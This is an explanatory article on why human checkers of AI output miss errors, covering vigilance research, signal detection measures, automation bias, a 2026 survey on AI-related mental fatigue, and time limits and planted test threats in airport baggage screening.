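# How to keep human checking of AI output reliable without exhausting staff

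## How attention, trust and skill fail when people check machines

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what a system produces and can correct it, reject it or switch the system off. In most offices, this means reading a drafted letter, a suggested diagnosis or a block of code, then approving it or sending it back. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and that companies selling chatbots tell users to check the answers. These safeguards assume that a person who looks at an error will usually notice it. Psychologists have studied that assumption since the 1940s, mostly with radar displays, X-ray images and flashing symbols, and have found it less reliable than one would like.

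In an invented example, a reviewer at an insurance company approves letters to customers that a language model drafts, before they go out. Late in the afternoon, she opens her 140th letter of the day, which gives the customer 60 days to appeal a decision. She approves it, although the policy, which is one click away, allows only 30.

At least seven explanations fit what she did, and they call for different remedies.

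| Possible cause | What happened at letter 140 | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mental fatigue: a short-term loss of capacity or willingness for mental effort after sustained work | She no longer had the energy to compare two documents | A break, or a shorter session |
| Boredom | Her eyes moved over the lines while she thought about something else | More varied work |
| Low prevalence: only a small share of items contain an error | She had not seen a wrong deadline for weeks and had stopped expecting one | Regular exposure to errors, with feedback on misses |
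| Automation complacency: reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually worked | She never opened the policy, because the letters normally match it | Figures on how often the system fails |
| Automation bias: the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment | She opened the policy, saw "30", and assumed the model knew of a newer rule | Looking up the deadline before reading the draft |
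| Lack of time | Her quota allowed 40 seconds per letter and the comparison takes two minutes | Fewer letters |
| Lack of skill | She did not know that deadlines vary by type of policy | Training, and practice without the machine |

A fifteen-minute break would help a tired reviewer a good deal, but it wouldn't make a complacent reviewer more careful or give an untrained one the missing knowledge. An organisation that responds to every missed error with more breaks will therefore use up staff hours and prevent only some of the misses. Records of missed errors can help tell the causes apart. Fatigue should make misses more frequent late in a session, whereas a complacent reviewer also misses errors early on. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge will miss a wrong deadline even with the policy open and all day to read it. In practice the causes mix, because a reviewer who is short of time has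 a good reason to trust the machine.

Unlike mental fatigue, which can come and go within an afternoon, burnout is a chronic state of exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by work stress. A person can be tired at four o'clock every day without being burnt out. If the work is stressful, it may wear staff down over a year even when a rest schedule helps them keep catching errors throughout each shift, so a high detection rate does not show that they are well.

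### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory stand-in for the radar display, in which a clock hand moved in regular steps against a plain white background and occasionally made a double jump that the observer had to report. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of his two-hour watches and declined more gently after that. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare targets during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. It depends on time on task, meaning how long the person has been checking since the last break or change of task.

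Mackworth also looked for ways to undo the decline. A half-hour break reduced or removed it, as did a telephone call in the middle of the watch or feedback on the observer's performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This last result deserves more attention from managers, since a reminder to be careful is the easiest remedy and probably the most common.

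The curve is a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals seldom follow it closely and that some studies find no decline at all. Hancock goes further and calls the decrement a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a dull monitoring task on someone who has no stake in it. But studies of drivers in automated cars and of military surveillance find similar declines, so the effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact, though its size in any particular job remains uncertain.

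There are two long-standing explanations for why attention declines during long watches. On the resource-depletion account, watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the person can replenish them, and only rest restores the supply. Helton and Russell (2015) mean the loss of particular executive processing resources and do not claim that willpower runs down in general. Defenders of this account can cite steeper declines when the discrimination is harder, and people's reports of stress and fatigue after a vigil. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) used questionnaires on workload and stress to test the opposing idea that observers simply become mindless, and later researchers cite their paper for the view that vigilance is taxing.

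According to the under-stimulation account, attention drifts to other thoughts because the task is too monotonous to hold it. This account fits experiments in which people did worse on an easy monitoring task alone than when they also had a second task, and others in which a more engaging version of the task improved performance. Some of the evidence for each account is hard to explain under the other. Some researchers have proposed that performance holds steady at a middle level of load, and one recent study found this, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that the result does not always replicate.

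According to a newer family of theories, known as cost-benefit accounts, a person's capacity for attention stays roughly constant rather than running out, but their willingness to use it changes. Sustaining attention means giving up other things they could be doing or thinking about, so when the effort seems to achieve nothing, people gradually reduce it, perhaps without consciously deciding to.

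Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the theories against each other in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They had 595 students watch for a 0 among Ds and backward Ds, each on screen for 40 milliseconds, with a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, one group saw an accuracy score and the other saw only a countdown. If resources run down, a score might make people try harder throughout, but it should not flatten the decline, because both groups rest for the same ten seconds. Yet over nine minutes, the group without scores became clearly worse at telling targets from non-targets, while the group with scores showed no measurable decline from first block to last. A second experiment, twice as long, gave a similar but weaker result. A third, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from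 feedback. Those students had performed better overall, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences in cognitive ability between the samples were responsible. The evidence therefore counts against pure depletion, but it does not justify promising a team that on-screen scores will keep them attentive.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains why vigilance declines over time. Someone who runs a review team can still find out what a checker does differently after an hour, which is an easier question to settle.

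### Two numbers instead of one

If people do save effort as they go, we would expect them to spend less time on each item and flag fewer items. Flagging less lowers the hit rate, the share of real errors that the checker catches, but it also lowers the false alarm rate, the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, stress that one cannot tell from the hit rate alone whether a checker has become worse at seeing errors or just more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance around 1960, separates the two.

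The theory pictures each item as leaving the checker with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Items with errors tend to produce more of it than sound items do, but the two bell curves overlap. The checker sets a cut-off, the response criterion, and flags whatever exceeds it. Two formulas recover the picture from the checker's record:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, both written as proportions between 0 and 1. The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the curve to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the checker cannot tell errors from sound items. The value c gives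 the position of the response criterion. Zero means no bias either way, a positive value means the checker wants a lot of evidence before flagging, and a negative value means she flags freely. Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, a rate of exactly 0 or 1 must be adjusted first; Robison and colleagues replaced 1 with 0.99 and 0 with 0.01.

Suppose the insurance reviewer starts her day with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10. Her sensitivity, d′, is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and her criterion, c, is 0. By late afternoon, H is 0.79 and F is 0.04. The z-values are about 0.81 and −1.75, so d′ is still about 2.56, but c has risen to about 0.47. She can tell a good letter from a bad one as well as she could in the morning, but she now wants more evidence before she objects.

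In a batch of 1,000 letters, 50 of which contain an error, she lets 5 bad letters reach customers when she applies her morning standard and 10 or 11 when she applies her afternoon standard. In the afternoon she also sends back about 78 letters instead of 140, and about half of her objections are justified, up from a third. A manager who looks only at the letters she flags will think she is improving.

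But the formulas can make inattention look like lower ability, which matters when readers are tired or bored. Suppose the reviewer keeps her morning standard but approves 12% of the letters without reading them. Her hit rate falls to 0.79, the same as before, but her false alarm rate falls only to about 0.09. The formulas then give a d′ of about 2.17 and a c of about 0.27, which looks like a loss of ability plus some reluctance to flag letters, although she judges the letters she reads just as she did in the morning. Klein and Feltmate warn that spells of inattention, which produce neither hits nor false alarms, are hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

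This is partly why the dispute over what declines has lasted so long. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory blamed a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor reported a real loss of sensitivity. A common reconciliation is that sensitivity falls mainly when items arrive fast and each requires a lot of processing. Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that most vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for the usual sensitivity measures to be trusted. Fraulini (2017) critically examined that objection.

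More recent studies vary how obvious the target is, which lets researchers estimate lapses separately. Using this method with 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found signs of stricter criteria, lower sensitivity and more lapses. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found stricter criteria and more lapses, but decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* does report lower sensitivity (d′) and stricter criteria in 56 people, and d′ also fell in Robison's experiments. But both used the plain formula for d′, and lapses can lower its result, as the 12% example shows. On balance,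 a team whose reviewers catch fewer errors in the fourth hour should first suspect reluctance to flag errors and skipped items, rather than a reduced ability to recognise errors.

Working professionals show much the same pattern. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analysed data from 66 airline security screeners who judged simulated X-ray images for up to four hours, or 1,000 images, without a break. Hits and false alarms both fell over the hours, while sensitivity did not change. The screeners also got faster, giving up sooner on bags where they had found nothing and spending less time actively searching after the first hour. Practice could explain some of the speed, but it should also have made them quicker to confirm a real threat once they had spotted it, and it did not. The data fit the idea that people save effort by searching less and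 flagging less, but do not prove it, because nobody measured what the screeners were trying to do.

### When errors are rare

Checkers can also miss errors because errors are rare, largely regardless of how long the shift is. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

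In an experiment from the late 1960s, which Klein and Feltmate recount, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the others. The experimenters varied how often one was larger, from 2% of trials to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as larger disks became more common. People who seldom see a target set a stricter criterion for reporting one, which is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible. But someone who approves every item in a stream with 1% errors is right 99% of the time and catches none of the errors.

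Wolfe's effect is distinct from the vigilance decrement. Wolfe and his colleagues also looked for changes over time on task and saw no definitive ones, apart from one instance of a stricter criterion, according to a review of work relevant to airport screening, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). Rest alone is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

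Because of this effect, reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as a model improves. To use invented catch rates, if a model errs in 100 of 1,000 letters and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, ten get out. If an improved model errs in only 10 letters and the reviewer now catches 70%, three get out. Customers are better off, but the reviewer now reads 1,000 letters to stop seven errors, and an organisation that still expects her to catch 90% will overestimate its own safety.

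### What automation leaves to people

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation almost inevitably produces this kind of job. Engineers automate the parts of a task that they know how to specify and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Mackworth's observers did badly at prolonged watching. Stepping in requires skill and a grasp of the current situation, and both fade when the machine does the work every day. Bainbridge called these problems the ironies of automation. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice the operator gets and the harder the cases she has to take over. Losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task is now called deskilling.

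Her argument was about industrial plants, but it also applies elsewhere. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes the same shift in power stations, air traffic control and baggage handling, where technology takes over the moment-to-moment work and people supervise. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and contend that long use of them erodes the critical thinking that oversight needs. Their work is a position paper, and its evidence on agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own work, so the size of the effect is still unclear. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it explains why skill is a cause alongside attention and trust. For example, a reviewer who used to write the letters herself knows where the deadlines come from, but a successor who has only ever approved drafts may not.

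### Text and code are not radar blips

Mackworth's observers watched for a known event that vanished in a moment, so they missed it if they looked away, whereas a wrong deadline stays on the page. Speed and colleagues similarly point out that X-ray screening officers can stop or reverse the belt, so a momentary lapse need not become an error. They note that performance in such self-paced work sometimes declines within minutes, sometimes much later and sometimes not at all. This is a reason not to expect field tests of time limits at airports, or of long reading sessions in breast screening, to reproduce Mackworth's curve. Someone who reads AI drafts at her own pace is closer to the screener than to the radar operator, unless a quota sets her pace.

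Most vigilance experiments also ask people to notice a physical difference, such as a longer line or a brighter flash, while a reviewer judges meaning. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, call earlier results on such cognitive tasks wildly inconsistent. In their experiment, people saw a column of four three-digit readings every 1.5 seconds and judged whether the numbers came from a "signal" source with a different average. Lapses increased between the first four minutes and the last four, and people who had lapsed became less inclined to guess "signal". But their estimates of the average also became more precise, which partly made up for the lapses and kept the overall change modest. This is mildly encouraging for people who review text, but a few minutes of judging columns of numbers can't show how well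 someone will perform in the third hour of a code review.

In other respects open-ended output is harder to check than any of these displays. A screener knows the categories of threat, but the reader of a long AI-written report has no such list, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that there is often no single correct answer to compare it with. The error may be an invented reference, a misread contract or a missing paragraph. Bad output also resembles good output, so even a rested and attentive reader can mistake one for the other. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and one in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual functions.

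The hit rate, H, is also harder to measure in real work than in an experiment. To compute it, someone has to know how many errors the checked items contained, including those that nobody flagged. Researchers know the total in an experiment because they planted the errors. Nobody has that total for a stack of AI-drafted reports, and two competent readers may disagree about whether a given sentence is wrong. An organisation that records only what its reviewers flag therefore cannot work out their hit rate.

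## Office workers who oversee AI tools: what the 2026 survey found

An employer that doesn't know what share of AI errors its reviewers catch can still ask them how tired they are and how many mistakes they think they make. In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and researchers at the University of California, Riverside asked 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies questions like these. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues published the results that March in Harvard Business Review, in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*.

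The phrase "AI brain fry" comes from one yes-or-no question. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark “brain fry,” new research finds*, the researchers asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, and 14% of those who used AI said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or slower decisions. One finance director spent hours going back and forth with an AI tool until she or he could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to return to it the next day.

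Because the question includes the word "ever", someone who was worn out for one afternoon counts the same as someone who was worn out for a year. Respondents also have to judge what caused their tiredness, and someone tired from a deadline who had a chatbot open all week could honestly answer either way.

The rate varied a lot by occupation. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* lists marketing highest at 25.9%, followed by human resources (19.3%), operations (17.9%) and software development (17.8%), with legal and compliance staff lowest at 5.6%. These figures come from small groups. Even if all 1,488 respondents used AI, 14% is only about 208 people, spread over a dozen occupations. If 100 marketers answered, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 35%. The gap between marketing and legal staff is probably real, but I would not base a staffing policy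 on the ranking of the occupations in between.

Respondents also rated their own productivity. Ratings were higher among people with two AI tools than among those with one, slightly higher with three, and lower beyond that. BCG's researchers recommend limiting the number of AI agents that one person oversees. But the survey compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show what would happen if an employee with three tools took on a fourth. The number of tools also doesn't capture how much work each one requires, which can range from an occasional click to overseeing an agent that writes code all day.

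### Tired, but less burnt out

The researchers defined oversight as how much people had to monitor, check or correct their tools. They found it the most mentally taxing kind of AI use. The table combines the differences reported in Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, and in Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*.

| Workers compared | What the first group reported |
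|---|---|
| High against low oversight of AI | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| With against without brain fry | 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors; 34% intended to leave, against 25% |
| Used AI to replace routine work, against those who did not | 15% lower burnout, but no less mental fatigue |
| Manager took time to answer questions about AI, against those whose manager did not | 15% less mental fatigue |
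| Employer expected more output because of AI, against those without that pressure | 12% more mental fatigue |
| Employer valued work-life balance, against those whose employer did not | 28% less mental fatigue |

Most of these percentages are differences between average questionnaire scores. If workers who did little oversight averaged 3.0 on a five-point fatigue scale, a score 12% higher would be 3.36. The 33% is also a difference in scores, but ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* wrongly reports it as the share of sufferers who had decision fatigue.

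The lower burnout deserves as much attention as the brain fry because both findings come from the same people answering the same kind of questions. Bedard and colleagues explain that burnout scales mostly measure emotional and physical distress, whereas oversight strains attention and working memory. On that account, someone who hands invoices to an AI tool and spends the afternoon checking letters it wrote may dread work less and still end the day exhausted. Kellerman, a co-author of the article, warns in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) that an employer who looks only for burnout will miss the brain fry. Axios reports that replacing routine tasks also reduces brain fry, but Search Engine Journal and ITPro report that mental fatigue did not change.

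Whether burnout falls may depend on what the employer does with the time saved. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI tools increased people's workload and burnout followed. That result is consistent with the survey if the firm filled the saved time with more work. People who are free to hand off their dull tasks may also have better jobs to begin with.

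### Why checking has no obvious end

The engineer Karen Feigh calls the work of checking AI output the "verification burden." When a model writes a draft, someone still has to check that it is right, which can take most of the knowledge and some of the time needed to write it.

*The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. They reported that AI tools saved them time, but that they also spent effort instructing the tools and reviewing, correcting and integrating the output. The researchers could not determine whether total mental workload had gone up or down. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) explained why it is hard to check less thoroughly: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it".

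A writer knows when a letter is finished. A checker who has found nothing wrong may have a sound letter in front of her, or may have missed the error, and the two look the same. Another reading lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose that a share p of reports contains an error and that one careful reading catches it with probability h. After n readings that find nothing, the probability that the report still contains an error is

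p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p]

With p = 0.20 and h = 0.60, one clean reading lowers the risk from 20% to about 9%, a second to about 4%, and a third to under 2%. Each reading takes about as much effort as the last but removes less risk. The formula also understates the remaining risk because it assumes the readings are independent, but a deadline that looked right the first time will usually look right the second time. The checker rarely knows p or h, so she usually can't calculate when to stop.

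She therefore has to stop for some other reason, such as meeting a quota, feeling confident or reaching the end of the day. This is one way tiredness could lead to missed errors, since a tired person may settle for less checking, much as the airport screeners in the previous section gave up sooner on bags where they had found nothing. The lack of a clear stopping point might also help explain the survey's ranking by occupation. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* reports that Bedard attributes the high rate in marketing to quality being subjective there, which makes it hard to say when a piece of content is done. A written list of what to check would at least give the reviewer a place to stop, though errors outside the list would get through.

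### What the survey can support

The survey does not show that oversight makes people commit more errors. It was cross-sectional, so it measured each person only once, and nobody examined the respondents' work. The 39% refers to how often people said they made major errors, which Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* describes as mistakes with consequences for safety, outcomes or significant decisions.

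Several explanations fit these results. Overseeing AI may tire people and lead them to make mistakes. People who make many errors may get tired from fixing them. An understaffed department may give its workers more AI output to check and less time to do any of their work properly. Or people who check carefully may notice more of their own mistakes, and so report more than less careful reviewers do.

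The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Mental fatigue differed more with an employer's attitude to work-life balance (28%) than with heavy oversight (12%). A supportive attitude may protect people, but workers who are fed up with their employer are also likely to give gloomy answers to many questions at once. That alone can make reported fatigue, errors and plans to leave rise together.

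BCG also advises companies on how to introduce AI, so it has a commercial interest in a problem that redesigning work can solve. That doesn't make the data wrong, but some of the causal claims made about them go further than they support. BCG's summary of the article by Bedard and colleagues states that brain fry "can increase employee errors". In The Work Forward, whose writer is a senior adviser to BCG, it "generates a 39% increase in major errors". The survey supports only the weaker claims that a minority of AI users recall being mentally exhausted by it, and that people whose tools need a lot of watching report somewhat more strain.

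To show that oversight causes errors, a researcher would have to randomly assign how much of it each reviewer does. Half the reviewers could check AI output for two hours a day and the other half for five, with comparable office work filling the rest of the day so that everyone works the same hours. The researcher would plant known errors in both groups' work at the same rate and in random order. If heavy oversight causes errors, the five-hour group should catch a smaller share of the planted ones. The comparison is necessary because a reviewer who never knew the rule will miss planted errors even when rested. One group's misses alone are therefore weak evidence of degraded judgement, although Mitchell and colleagues call them direct evidence. To distinguish a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, the researcher would need roughly 200 planted errors per group under the usual statistical standards,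 and more if the misses cluster in a few people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. An experimenter can randomly assign the effort required, but not the attitudes people already hold. The finding on effort concerns a single correction and doesn't show what happens after five hours of checking.

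Each reviewer should also stay in one condition throughout the experiment. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models what happens when people change their behaviour as they see more algorithmic advice. If they gradually develop automation bias, the estimated effect of the advice becomes more distorted the longer the experiment runs. For example, a reviewer who learns to trust the machine on Monday may still be less careful on Tuesday, when she is supposed to be in the comparison group.

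### Do people decide worse as the day goes on?

People with brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people enough to worsen their later decisions. Unlike brain fry, it has a large literature based on observed behaviour. Its most famous study found that judges granted parole far more often in the morning or after a food break than at other times. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. One of the 23 analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, when they issued many forecasts in a day.

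*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of this evidence is weak. Researchers usually searched existing records for a pattern over the day, without specifying beforehand what would count as fatigue. Critics of the parole study argued that it probably overestimated the effect. Persson, a co-author of the 2025 paper, had himself reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of their first patients but only about 20% of their last.

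The team therefore had a journal accept its plan before it got access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls that 174 nurses handled for a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-level scale. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived, and the system assigned calls to both groups more or less at random. The morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours on average and the new arrivals for about half an hour. If fatigue pushes people towards safe and easy answers, the morning nurses should have given higher urgency ratings than the new arrivals and more often chosen their own most common rating for that type of complaint.

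Fatigue hardly changed urgency ratings, which were 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Comparisons before and after breaks showed a slight difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

The same records could easily have produced a paper reporting that fatigue affects nurses' decisions. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight, but people who ring a nurse at midnight may be sicker. An employer that plots its reviewers' decisions by the hour can likewise mistake the effect of difficult items for fatigue if those items tend to arrive late.

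This is the strongest field test described here, and it should lower confidence that a working day of judgements generally changes how people decide. It does not settle whether this happens in AI review. Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and they tested for shifts in the ratings rather than for mistakes. If tired nurses had rated some callers too high and others too low, the average could have stayed the same. The work was also less dense than much AI review, with about 21 calls in a typical shift and nearly five minutes between them. Nurses had to question a live caller each time instead of approving a finished draft. The null result is compatible with the survey, because people can feel drained and still give the same answers.

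There is less research on how judgement changes within a session of reading machine text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges to pick which of two opinion pieces a human had written. In fact, both writers had access to the same chatbot, and the only difference was that one had been warned about AI detection software. Judges picked the warned writer's piece about 54% of the time in the early, middle and late parts of their sessions, which Tabach interprets as an absence of fatigue. But guessing would have given 50%, so the judges had almost no skill to lose, and they averaged only eight pairs each.

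The annotators in *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) did work closer to that of an AI reviewer. They checked sentences that a language model had written for a Ukrainian test of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. At least two people independently reviewed each set of sentences in the annotation round, and the researchers revised 284 sets as a result. Double checking could also reveal fatigue if each reviewer got the sets in a different random order. The same set would then reach one reviewer early in a session and another late, so better sentences could not explain a drop in rejections over the session.

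## Airport baggage screeners: time limits, rotation and planted test images

Unlike most offices that review AI output, airport security has a legal limit on how long someone may check without stopping and a routine record of what checkers miss. Under the European Commission's aviation security rules (2023), people who screen bags by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then spend at least ten minutes without reviewing any. The rule covers cabin and hold baggage, but only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners do not have to rest during the ten minutes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) describes teams that rotate through the positions at a checkpoint, so a screener may leave the screen to search passengers by hand or help them unload their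 belongings.

The 20-minute limit on X-ray screening apparently isn't based on measurements of screeners at work. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call it a precaution without clear evidence on how long screeners can sustain their performance. It probably comes from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, which often found that performance dropped after about 15 minutes. This origin is uncertain, since Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite only a personal communication from one airport security expert for it.

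The 20-minute limit still appears to be in force in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) changes the requirements for explosive detection dogs and airport supplies, among other things, but not the limit. The UK kept the EU regulation after Brexit but has since revoked the chapters on screening. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026), the government moved their content, where appropriate, into directions that it keeps secret for security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check whether British screeners still have the same limit.

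### Fictional threats in real bags

Screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, so their ordinary work gives little evidence of whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system of planted errors. Planted errors are known errors that someone puts into the work stream to measure whether checkers catch them.

1. The software picks passengers' bags at random and adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat to the picture of each one. The threat's position varies, and nothing warns the screener.
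2. The screener judges the picture like any other. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied in 2023, screeners had 20 seconds to decide, and had to mark any suspicious object and assign it to a category.
3. A message then confirms the catch or points out the miss, with the planted threat still on the screen. If the screener flagged a bag that had no planted threat, the message makes that clear too.
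4. The software stores the result under the screener's own login for at least 12 months.
5. At the airport in the 2023 study, staff screened every bag with a planted threat a second time, in case it also contained a real one.

The stored results give each screener's hit rate. The EU rules also let airports show a recorded picture of a whole bag with a threat inside. The screener must then be unable to see the real bags, because a picture that matched none of them would reveal the test. The same screener must not get the same picture again within 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

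Planting test images makes threats more common. Buser and colleagues report averages that imply about 2.2% of images contained a planted threat, or roughly three in a 20-minute session. That is far more than screeners would otherwise see, but still low compared with laboratory experiments, so planting probably reduces the low-prevalence effect without removing it. But screeners also look for items other than weapons, and they sent 11% to 12% of all bags for a manual search, some because of items such as water bottles.

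Planted threats could also make the work more motivating. A screener who finds a gun several times an hour, and is told so immediately, has a better reason to keep searching than one who never finds anything. But a screener who learns that every gun is fake may treat the search as a game or resent the monitoring. Buser and Latscha analysed results only from screeners who received planted threats, so neither study can show how planting affects motivation or whether it makes people catch more real weapons.

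At the airport in the 2023 study, the system logged which bags a screener rejected, but not which of those contained a prohibited article. The records therefore give a reject rate but not a false alarm rate, and cannot be used to distinguish lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Individual scores are also noisy. Latscha and colleagues mention that airports usually assess only screeners who have judged at least 20 planted images in six months. A screener who catches 17 out of 20 could have a true hit rate from about 64% to 95%.

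### Up to an hour at the screen

For the 2023 study, a national aviation authority let screeners at one international airport exceed the limit, on condition that the researchers monitor detection and stop if security was at risk. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to two groups and later kept only those who had completed at least eight sessions. The 22 screeners in one group could work for up to 60 minutes and stop sooner if they felt tired or unable to concentrate. The 19 in the other group continued to change position after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a separate room near the checkpoint and judged 436,512 images over 18 weeks.

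This number makes the results look more precise than they are, because only planted threats reveal whether a screener is missing things. The analysis of hit rates in the 60-minute group used 6,332 planted threats.

The two groups caught almost the same share of threats, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. But screeners differed a lot, and with about 20 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 4.5 percentage points either way. A study of this size could easily have failed to detect a 4.5-point drop from longer sessions, which would mean nearly a third more missed threats.

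Screeners in the 60-minute group averaged about 35 minutes per session, but most sessions probably ended for reasons other than a need to stop. The screeners noted on a sheet why they had stopped early, and they attributed only 129 of 1,170 sessions to their own choice. A short survey is a better guide to what they wanted, although only 15 of them completed it. On average, those 15 found it hard to continue after about 39 minutes and considered 32 minutes the best length.

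Because screeners were free to stop, the results from the later minutes are also hard to interpret. Suppose half of the screeners would drop from a 90% hit rate to 80% after 40 minutes, but they feel tired and leave. Everyone still screening in the 50th minute would have a 90% hit rate, and the records would show no decline. An airport that made 60 minutes compulsory on the basis of those records would get a lower hit rate than the study did. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to airports with fixed sessions.

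### When the bags come quickly

In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time when task load (the number of images a screener judged per minute) was high. It did not decline significantly at low or average loads.

Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern in 2016, in records of planted threats from sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that the hit rate in that study was stable when images came slowly. When images came faster than the median pace of 5.4 a minute, it dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Screeners went from missing 6% of threats to missing 13%, and most of that increase came after 20 minutes, when the EU rule would have moved them off screening.

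Latscha and colleagues studied 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 screeners at one European airport over two years, about a hundred times as many threats as in the 60-minute group. They found a decline even at a low load, and a steeper one at a high load. The table shows what the two teams' published models predict for a typical screener. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and low and high loads are defined the same way.

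| Task load | 60-minute group: early | 60-minute group: late | Latscha and colleagues: early | Latscha and colleagues: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Average | 87% | 85% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| High | 87% | 81% | 87.1% | 86.3% |

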